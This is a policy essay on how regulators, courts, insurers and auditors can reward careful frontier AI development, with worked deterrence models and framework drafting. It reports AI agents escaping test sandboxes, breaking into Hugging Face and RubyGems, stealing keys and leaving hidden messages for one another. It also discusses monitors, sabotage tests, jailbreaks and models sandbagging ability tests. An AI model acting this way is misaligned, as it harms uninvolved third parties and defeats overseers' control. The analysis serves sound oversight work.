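# How outside oversight can reward responsible AI development and penalise shortcuts

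## Who oversees AI developers, and why cutting corners can pay

The outside overseers of AI development are bodies that can inspect, judge, punish or reward an AI company without being part of it. They include regulators, state attorneys general (the chief law officers of US states), government testing institutes, courts, insurers and hired auditors. They are most concerned with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

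Until 2026, frontier developers mostly policed themselves. From May 2024 on, twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but no authority could fine them for breaking them. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Milder laws then passed in California (SB 53, September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act, December 2025) and Illinois (the AI Safety Measures Act, July 2026), while the European Union phased in its AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine such laws, bills and voluntary codes. It found the same core in all nine, which is that a developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models and acts to reduce them.

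A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to explain how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff.

These laws reach few companies. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its stricter duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU's most demanding duties start at 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth as many. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above SB 53's threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds.

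### The shortcuts and what they save

A developer takes a shortcut when it leaves out or weakens a safety practice to save time or money. Five kinds of shortcut come up repeatedly in the new laws and in the cases authorities have begun to bring.

Developers can release a model sooner by shortening its testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, evaluators should have adequate time with a model before release. Kodama and Chen give the recommended minimum as twenty business days. A developer that allows only five reaches the market three weeks earlier. Nobody outside the companies knows well how common this is. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, found in its 2025 AI Safety Index that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such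 as biological or cyber-terrorism. The other four may have tested without publishing the results, and the index predates most of the enforceable rules.

Developers test models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and weak containment saves them engineering work, monitoring and computing overhead. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 autonomous agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a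 cybersecurity test. OpenAI afterwards promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, which gives some idea of the work that better containment would have required. Anthropic's Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Skipping a safety report, or publishing a thin one, saves staff time. It also withholds evidence that could be used against the developer in a later lawsuit, such as a description of a known risk. In California, a vague safety framework has a similar appeal because it gives the developer fewer specific commitments to break.

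Poor security saves money and spares researchers much inconvenience. But it puts at risk the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone who copies them can use to run the model. Signatories of the Code of Practice must at a minimum protect the weights from non-state outsiders and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

A developer that doesn't report an incident can avoid an inquiry and bad press. According to Xinhua's summary, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests, and that it had made only 27 of them public. No court has decided the case. The gap also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because SB 53 requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The law's list of reportable incidents consists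 mostly of events that kill or injure someone, realise a catastrophic risk, or involve a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, so many sandbox escapes would fall outside it.

All five shortcuts are tempting because the developer keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the risk. The July escape did compromise parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and a company with a reputation for carelessness may lose customers. But Hugging Face had to investigate and clean up an intrusion it had no part in causing, and the intruders reached five customer datasets. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) made this point at the start of *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, its announcement of the suit against OpenAI, arguing that ordinary people should not have to pay to guard against the company's unsafe experiments.

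### The overseers and their powers

An overseer can change that calculation only if it can find out what a developer does and then reward or penalise the developer for it. The main oversight bodies differ widely in their ability to do each.

| Overseer | Can it see inside a developer? | Can it give orders? | Can it punish? | Can it reward? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models) | Yes: it can demand information and evaluate models | Yes | Yes: fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | Slightly: fewer demands on companies that sign the Code | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
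| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a court | Yes, through a court | No | SB 53 since January 2026; general consumer law long before |
| New York attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a court | Yes, through a court | No | RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois attorney general | Yes, by subpoena, and audit reports on request | Only through a court | Yes, through a court | No | Act signed 6 July 2026; frameworks and audits due from 1 January 2028 |
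| CAISI (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Only where a developer agrees | No | No | No | First agreements in 2024, three more in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only where a developer agrees | No | No | No | November 2023 |
| Courts | Yes, once a case has begun | Yes | Yes | No, though proof of care can defeat a negligence claim | Long-standing |
| Insurers | Only what an applicant discloses | No, but they can attach conditions to cover | By refusing cover or raising its price | Yes: cheaper or wider cover | No fixed date |
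| Private auditors | As far as a contract or law allows | No | No | Indirectly, through a favourable report | Voluntary so far; compulsory and yearly in Illinois from 1 January 2028 |

The government bodies with the most access to unreleased models cannot penalise developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a June 2026 executive order left this testing voluntary. A developer that dislikes the results can ignore them or stop taking part. The UK AI Security Institute's testing is also voluntary.

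Attorneys general, by contrast, can go to court, but they usually start from an event that is already public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the company at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). He sued on 16 November. The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told investigators, but the inquiry began only after a highly visible failure. A developer whose shortcut causes no visible harm may never receive a subpoena.

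Bonta's suit also shows that an attorney general can act without a frontier AI law. The claims that Xinhua lists rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both far broader than SB 53. Other states have found similar ways to act. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they say its chatbot does to children and vulnerable adults, and that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the hack in August. OpenAI replied to California that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. If that is right, it is as much a reason for concern about the other laboratories as a defence of OpenAI.

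The Illinois law comes closer to giving the state's attorney general regular information about developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, with the full report available to the attorney general on request. The audits don't start until 2028.

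On paper, the EU AI Office is the best equipped of the public overseers because it can both investigate and punish, but it has not yet used its power to punish. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information about their escaped agents in October 2026, and that in early December it was preparing formal investigations but had opened none. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches when the inquiry became public. If the sceptical lawyers prevail, the Office may be unable to punish weak containment before release, when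 containment matters most.

The table shows few rewards for responsible development. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, warn that companies outside the Code of Practice, such as Meta, may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing therefore lightens a company's administrative load, but this benefit is modest, and every signatory gets it whether or not its practices are any better. Only insurers could directly charge careful developers less than careless ones, and they see only what the applicant shows them.

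### When care pays

Whether these powers make a difference depends on how a developer weighs them against the saving from cutting corners. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of that choice in 1968, in an essay reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

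Someone who treats a risk as equal to its average cost compares the gain from a shortcut with the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that the overseer imposes it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give an example in *Public Enforcement of Law*. A precaution costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm. The authorities catch one violation in four and fine the violator $4,000. Skipping the precaution saves $700 but costs $1,000 in fines on average, so taking it is cheaper. If the fine were halved, the expected penalty would drop to $500 and skipping the precaution would be cheaper.

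For AI developers the comparison needs two additions. An overseer sometimes punishes a careful company by mistake, and it may offer rewards as well as penalties. Write:

- G for the gain from the shortcut
- S for the sanction
- p for the chance that a careless developer is punished, and f for the chance that a careful one is
- R for the reward
- a for the chance that a careful developer receives the reward, and b for the chance that a careless one does

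A careless developer can expect G − pS + bR. A careful one can expect aR − fS. Taking care is the better choice when the careful developer's total is the larger, and rearranging the terms gives the condition:

(p − f)S + (a − b)R > G

The left side is the advantage that oversight gives careful developers over those that cut corners, and the right side is what a developer gives up by being careful. The sanction and the reward each add to the left side in proportion to how well the overseer can tell the two kinds of developer apart. If the overseer punishes both equally often, then p equals f and even a very large fine adds nothing to the left side.

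The term for mistaken punishment comes from a result that Polinsky and Shavell credit to a 1986 paper by Png. Letting the guilty off weakens deterrence, and so does punishing the innocent, because a company that may be fined even when it behaves well has less to gain from doing so. In their version, the authorities detect guilty and innocent parties at the same rate and then make errors of judgement. If an overseer examines half of all developers, and faults 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones it examines, then p is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and f is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

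This example uses those two values with a gain of 100, a sanction of 400 and a reward of 50, in any common unit. A careful developer has a 0.9 chance of the reward and a careless one has a 0.5 chance. The sanction then contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100 and the reward contributes 0.4 × 50 = 20. The left side is 120, which is more than the gain of 100, so a developer does better by being careful.

If the overseer gets worse at its job, the shortcut can start to pay even though the fine and the reward stay the same size. Suppose the overseer catches only 40% of the careless developers it examines, which lowers p to 0.2. Suppose it also starts to grant the reward based on documents alone, so a careless developer with tidy files has the same 0.9 chance of getting it as a careful one. This is paper compliance, which means producing the required documents without changing the practice they describe.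 The sanction now contributes 0.15 × 400 = 60 and the reward contributes nothing, so the left side is 60 and the shortcut pays.

Either change alone would have removed the incentive. With only the drop in p, the left side is 80. With only the rise in b, it is exactly 100, and the developer has no financial reason to prefer care. More mistaken punishment has a similar effect. If f rises from 0.05 to 0.15 in the original case, the left side again falls to 80, even though the overseer catches as many careless developers as before.

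The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Statutes set out at least part of S. Nobody can yet estimate p with any confidence for frontier developers because the laws are so new, and G depends on what a few weeks' lead is worth to a particular company at a particular time. The condition is useful for showing which quantity a given reform would raise or lower.

### What the condition leaves out

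The gain from a shortcut, G, depends on what rivals do, although the condition treats it as a fixed number for a single company. Three weeks of extra testing puts a developer at a much greater disadvantage if its competitors skip theirs. A rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of skipping, which may be part of why companies sometimes ask for regulation. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such rules can also burden smaller competitors, and asking for them can improve a company's image after a security incident, so the request alone is weak evidence of how careful OpenAI intends to be.

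Employees' interests can also differ from their company's. A shortcut that isn't worth the risk for the company may be worth it for a manager with a launch date to meet. Polinsky and Shavell note that a firm can punish its staff with nothing worse than lost pay and dismissal, which may be too weak to prevent misconduct such as bid-rigging. These penalties could also be too weak to stop an engineer from switching off a monitor that slows down an experiment.

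People also have motives other than money. Becker allowed for this by counting greater "law-abidingness", which he thought education might produce, among the things that reduce offending. People at a frontier developer may test a model thoroughly because they fear what it could do, because they promised to, or because they would be ashamed to have skipped it. The condition leaves out these motives unless someone gives them a monetary value.

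For oversight, integrity means keeping to one's stated safety practices when that is costly and nobody is checking. When nobody checks, careful and careless developers face the same chance of punishment and the same chance of reward, so the left side of the condition is zero while G is still positive. The shortcut is then more profitable, and a developer that takes care anyway is showing integrity. Good conduct under strong oversight is much weaker evidence of integrity, because a company with no scruples would behave the same way whenever the left side exceeds G. Better evidence comes from cases where a shortcut would have saved money and no outsider was looking, such as the containment of an experimental model that the company had not yet announced.

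## Writing down what counts as responsible development

An overseer can't penalise shortcuts or reward developers for avoiding them until someone has written down what responsible development requires. The wording of that standard matters as much as the penalty for breaking it, because if careless developers can meet the standard as easily as careful ones, even an overseer who applies it without error will treat them alike.

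Lawmakers have three main options. They can name outcomes that a developer must avoid, name practices that it must follow, or let it write its own safety framework and then require it to follow that framework.

### What an overseer can check under each

Outcomes are the simplest to write down. A law might penalise any developer whose model helps to cause a mass-casualty attack. The overseer would have to prove that the harm happened and that the model contributed to it, but wouldn't need a view on how to test models. Such a law also goes out of date slowly, because deaths and financial losses mean the same thing whatever the technology. But catastrophes are rare, so a developer can take shortcuts and gamble that none will happen. Suppose carelessness raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% a year to 1%. After ten years, about 90% of careless developers would still have a clean record,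 compared with about 99% of careful ones.

An overseer can check a developer's practices before any harm occurs. If a rule gives outside evaluators twenty business days with a model, the overseer can use access logs to check whether they got that time. But a developer can follow the rule's wording and still defeat its purpose, for instance by giving evaluators a restricted version of the model for the full twenty days.

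Practices also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, lists changes to the company's cybersecurity tests in five successive reports between April 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting results on hacking exercises at high-school and college level because they had become too easy for its models. A statute that named the April 2025 tests would have needed an amendment within months.

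A developer can revise its own framework much faster than a legislature can revise a statute, and it knows its systems better than any lawmaker does. The overseer's job is to compare what the developer did with what it wrote, which works only if the framework is precise. A developer can game this process when it drafts the framework, by promising little or by making vague promises.

Even frameworks have fallen behind advances in AI capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the company's most advanced models as not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. OpenAI first gave a model its "High" cybersecurity rating in February 2026. By August it had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The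 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for that level, but it committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified some. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and begun another version of the framework.

### How California and the EU combine them

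California's SB 53 relies mainly on frameworks that developers write for themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state took this approach because companies hold much of the technical expertise and a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work. The state trusts companies to design their own practices but keeps the power to verify what they claim.

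The law does set minimum content for a large developer's framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists some of the required topics, including governance, mitigation, cybersecurity, the use of national and international standards, and catastrophic risk from internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it). The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't specify how good that approach has to be. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework should be.

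SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the role of third parties, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

SB 53 addresses outcomes mostly through its definitions. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and developers' duties concern risks of that size. This threshold is high, and Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very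 light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for legislators before the final votes.

The EU Code of Practice also has each company write a framework, but it specifies more of the content. It sets minimum practices for testing time and security, and it names four risks every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory then defines its own risk levels and decides which it will accept.

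OpenAI's documents suggest that a compulsory list of risks can make a company address a risk without making it set a standard it could fail. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and SB 53, covered harmful manipulation, most likely because the Code requires it. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and sets no levels for it, although it sets them for the other three risks.

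### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, without definitive proof that it belonged in that category. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and the company couldn't rule out that the model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

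That rating made the *Preparedness Framework*'s row for models with High cyber capability apply. The row lists security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised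 to make the intended meaning more explicit.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. In the row's risk column, OpenAI describes how a model could get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A reader could infer that the misalignment safeguards are meant for that combination. But the safeguards column, where the company set out what it would do, contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, took High cyber capability alone to be the trigger, though it qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

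Another part of the framework is just as unclear. Under long-range autonomy, it calls for a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken literally, that would also cover the earlier models that OpenAI had rated High for biology. But this wording appears in a column headed "Potential response", in a table of risks that OpenAI was still researching. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, had objected to moving autonomy into that table.

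Even if OpenAI is right about the text, its compliance depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't prove the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, which includes acting without human direction. Still, OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out High capability, but didn't apply the misalignment safeguards even though it couldn't measure autonomy well.

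The answer mattered because OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also said the monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

There is no public sign that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, so developers still don't know whether a court would accept a company's own reading of an unclear promise. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later he said he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), though the case he was pursuing then concerned sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot. In September he said his team was "looking very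 closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). His subpoena that month and his lawsuit in November arose from the Hugging Face breach.

### Why a developer might promise less

A law that holds developers to their own frameworks can punish the wrong company, because a vague framework contains fewer commitments to break. Suppose one developer promises twenty days of outside testing and delivers fifteen, while another promises "appropriate" testing and delivers five. Only the more careful developer has broken its framework. In the condition for when care benefits a developer, vague wording lowers p, the chance that a careless developer is punished, and ambitious wording raises f, the chance that a careful one is.

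OpenAI's next move fits this incentive, although it also has a more innocent explanation. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it, rather than the *Preparedness Framework*, as the company's framework under SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* links each capability level to particular kinds of safeguard. In the newer document, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring risks to "acceptable levels". OpenAI says it did this because the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices beyond what the law requires and uses different definitions of risk. A company could reasonably want one document for regulators and another that its researchers can change freely. Whatever the motive, a prosecutor would find the newer document's commitment much harder to enforce than the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

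Requiring minimum content is one remedy. It prevents a developer from leaving out a whole subject but, as the passage on manipulation suggests, does less to prevent a developer from covering a subject superficially. California could go further by requiring every framework to state, for each risk, what triggers a safeguard, what the safeguard must achieve and what happens if it fails.

SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets outsiders see when a developer weakens its commitments, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. On that view, OpenAI could have stayed clearly within the law by amending the disputed row before it released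 the model.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The ban could cover promises a company makes outside its official framework, including those that remain in the *Preparedness Framework*. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer can more easily show good faith when the wording can be read two ways.

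Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. An attorney general could argue for the same approach to safety frameworks, and a legislature could write it into law. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, because any ambiguity would count against them. They might also promise less, so the rule would work best alongside stronger requirements for what a framework must contain.

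### When a low floor reduces safety

A legislature that sets a minimum standard has to choose how high to set it and who must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak rule makes products less safe than no rule.

The model has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer moves first and raises safety from zero to x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it from x to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y. If the firms split it equally, their profits are:

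- developer: y/2 − x²
- specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety whatever the developer has done, because any further safety would cost more than the specialist's half of the extra revenue. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below what the firms already achieve. Final safety falls by a fifth, because the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if it gets no help. The developer can stop spending on safety and collect half the revenue from a product at 0.40, which is 0.20, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business.

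The formulas of Laufer and colleagues give these results for an equal split:

| Minimum for the specialist | Minimum for the developer | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
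| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A very low minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose more by stopping its safety work than it would gain from half the revenue of such an unsafe product. Minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 cause the damage. Above that range, safety improves, but the developer does only enough to keep the specialist from walking away, and the specialist earns nothing.

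Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum of this harmful kind exists whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of effort, as they do here. Laufer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the firms could choose between spending on safety and on performance. They found the same effect when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

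In the last row of the table, each firm has to meet a minimum. Safety doubles and both firms earn more than without regulation. A simple promise to each other wouldn't have achieved this. If the developer had contributed 0.50 on trust, the specialist would have done best to stop at 0.75, which would have raised its own profit to 0.313 and cut the developer's to 0.125. The rule makes it safe for the developer to go first. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 is a poor test of the idea because, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company had originally opposed the law.

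The backfiring result doesn't apply directly to SB 53 or the Code of Practice, because they bind the developers of general-purpose models, and a developer that must meet a minimum standard itself can't leave that part of the work to the specialist. The result is more relevant to rules that cover hospitals, banks or app makers but not the underlying model.

Several of the assumptions also fit catastrophic risk badly. In the model, a specialist can make up for any safety work the developer skips. A company building a medical chatbot can add filters and check answers, but it can't secure the developer's model weights or contain an experimental model on the developer's servers. Customers in the model also pay for all the safety they get, whereas much of the harm from an escaped agent or a biological attack would fall on people who never bought the product. A weak rule can't reduce a developer's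 work on such a risk if the developer would do none without regulation. And both firms in the model either obey the rule or leave the market, so it leaves out firms that comply only on paper.

The warning for AI is that when a regulator makes one company answerable for the safety of a finished product, that company's suppliers have a reason to put less effort into safety. A modest standard makes it cheaper for them to do so.

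### Scores that rise with general ability

Overseers could avoid some of these drafting problems by requiring a certain score on a safety test, since a number leaves less room for argument than a word like "appropriate". But many safety tests partly measure general ability, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve.

A test might check whether a coding agent deletes work that a user wanted to keep. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex specifically to avoid this, using a simulated user who made conflicting edits. A higher score on such a test could come from that training, or from a new model being better at following instructions and keeping track of files. Greater general capability can also raise scores on tests for false statements, because a more capable model has learned more facts, and on tests for disguised harmful requests, because it is better at interpreting text.

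Better scores of this kind still benefit users, but they are a weak basis for rewards because a developer that did no extra safety work would collect the reward too. In the earlier condition, this would bring a and b closer together, where a and b are the chances that a careful and a careless developer, respectively, get the reward.

An overseer can partly correct for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. As an invented example, suppose that across many models the typical safety score is 12 plus 0.8 times the score on a general ability test. One developer's model scores 70 for ability and 70 for safety, and another's scores 50 for ability and 60 for safety. The first has the higher safety score, but a typical model of its ability would get 68, so it is only 2 points better than expected. The second is 8 points better than the expected 52, which is stronger evidence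 of deliberate safety work. A developer could game the adjusted score by having its model underperform on the ability test. The adjustment also doesn't measure danger, because a highly capable model can be safer than expected for its ability and still be riskier than a less capable one.

An overseer might misread some test results, because a higher score can mean that a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 90% of a set of tasks that involved breaking into web applications, compared with 87% for its predecessor.

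Tests that attack the safeguards come closer to measuring the developer's work. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours finding a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's protections across many requests. An overseer could require that skilled testers fail to find one within a set number of hours. It would have to use testers of similar skill each time, because OpenAI observed that more skilled teams broke through faster.

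### Rewriting a clause so that an outsider can check it

The disputed promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is worth redrafting. It calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when a model with High cyber capability is deployed internally at large scale. An outsider can't tell from this how many users make a deployment large, whether autonomy matters or what the safeguards must achieve. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in an appendix but says they are not a definitive checklist. Its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and its leadership can overrule the group.

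A checkable version might read:

> Before more than 50 employees can use a new model, or before it runs more than 1,000 unattended tasks in a day, the company will run the three cybersecurity tests in Annex A. If the model passes the threshold on all three, the company will treat it as High, whatever its autonomy. While a High model is in internal use, a monitor will review every action that reaches outside the model's sandbox and block dangerous actions before they take effect. Before use begins, an outside tester will stage 200 attempts at sabotage or escape, and the monitor must block at least 190. The head of safety will sign a report of the results and send it to the external auditor within five working days. If the monitor stops working, internal use will stop within one hour.

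The figures are illustrative, but an auditor could check each one against account records, task logs, test results and signature dates. The clause would have left little room for dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would have been in breach if more than 50 employees were using the model, because it passed all three thresholds and the company's monitoring of internal use reviewed actions only after they had happened.

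The target of 190 out of 200 would be hard to meet. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor OpenAI used to detect customer misuse caught 88.8% of the model's risky responses, and only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. Detecting sabotage is a different task, but a monitor with that many false alarms would often interrupt legitimate work. A developer might reasonably start with a lower target and raise it on a published schedule.

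The numbers would also become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to key definitions every year, and argues that a federal law would need an agency with the power to make such changes itself. A developer could similarly keep the tests and thresholds in an annex and review them every six months. Any weaker threshold should apply only to models whose testing has not yet begun, so that the developer cannot loosen the annex when a model is about to fail.

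## Finding out what developers do

A precise promise doesn't deter shortcuts if the overseer never learns that the developer broke it. Overseers of AI can find out in five main ways: compulsory incident reports, periodic risk reports, formal requests for information, inspection, and employees who come forward. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 illustrate how well incident reporting works, since OpenAI formally reported only one of them to the EU.

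### The Hugging Face and RubyGems break-ins

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. They got around both limits, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded when the store crashed in early July didn't realise that the agents had built a message board. The company rebuilt the store and restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were online again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

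People learned of the break-in in this order:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. Its website said it had told law enforcement, as The National (2026) reported.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
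- **26 August:** OpenAI published a full technical report.

OpenAI also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear whether OpenAI told the US government. When The National asked two days after the announcement, the FBI declined to comment and the White House's cyber office had not replied.

OpenAI's alarm came three days after the victim's announcement and about seven weeks after its own staff had seen the first signs. Reporting deadlines usually run from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

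The other break-in happened earlier but came to light later. It targeted RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share packages for the Ruby language. On 12 May the registry suspended new sign-ups for four days, and it removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Four months later, three outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. According to Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), one clue was that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. The packages also tried to steal users' access keys, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

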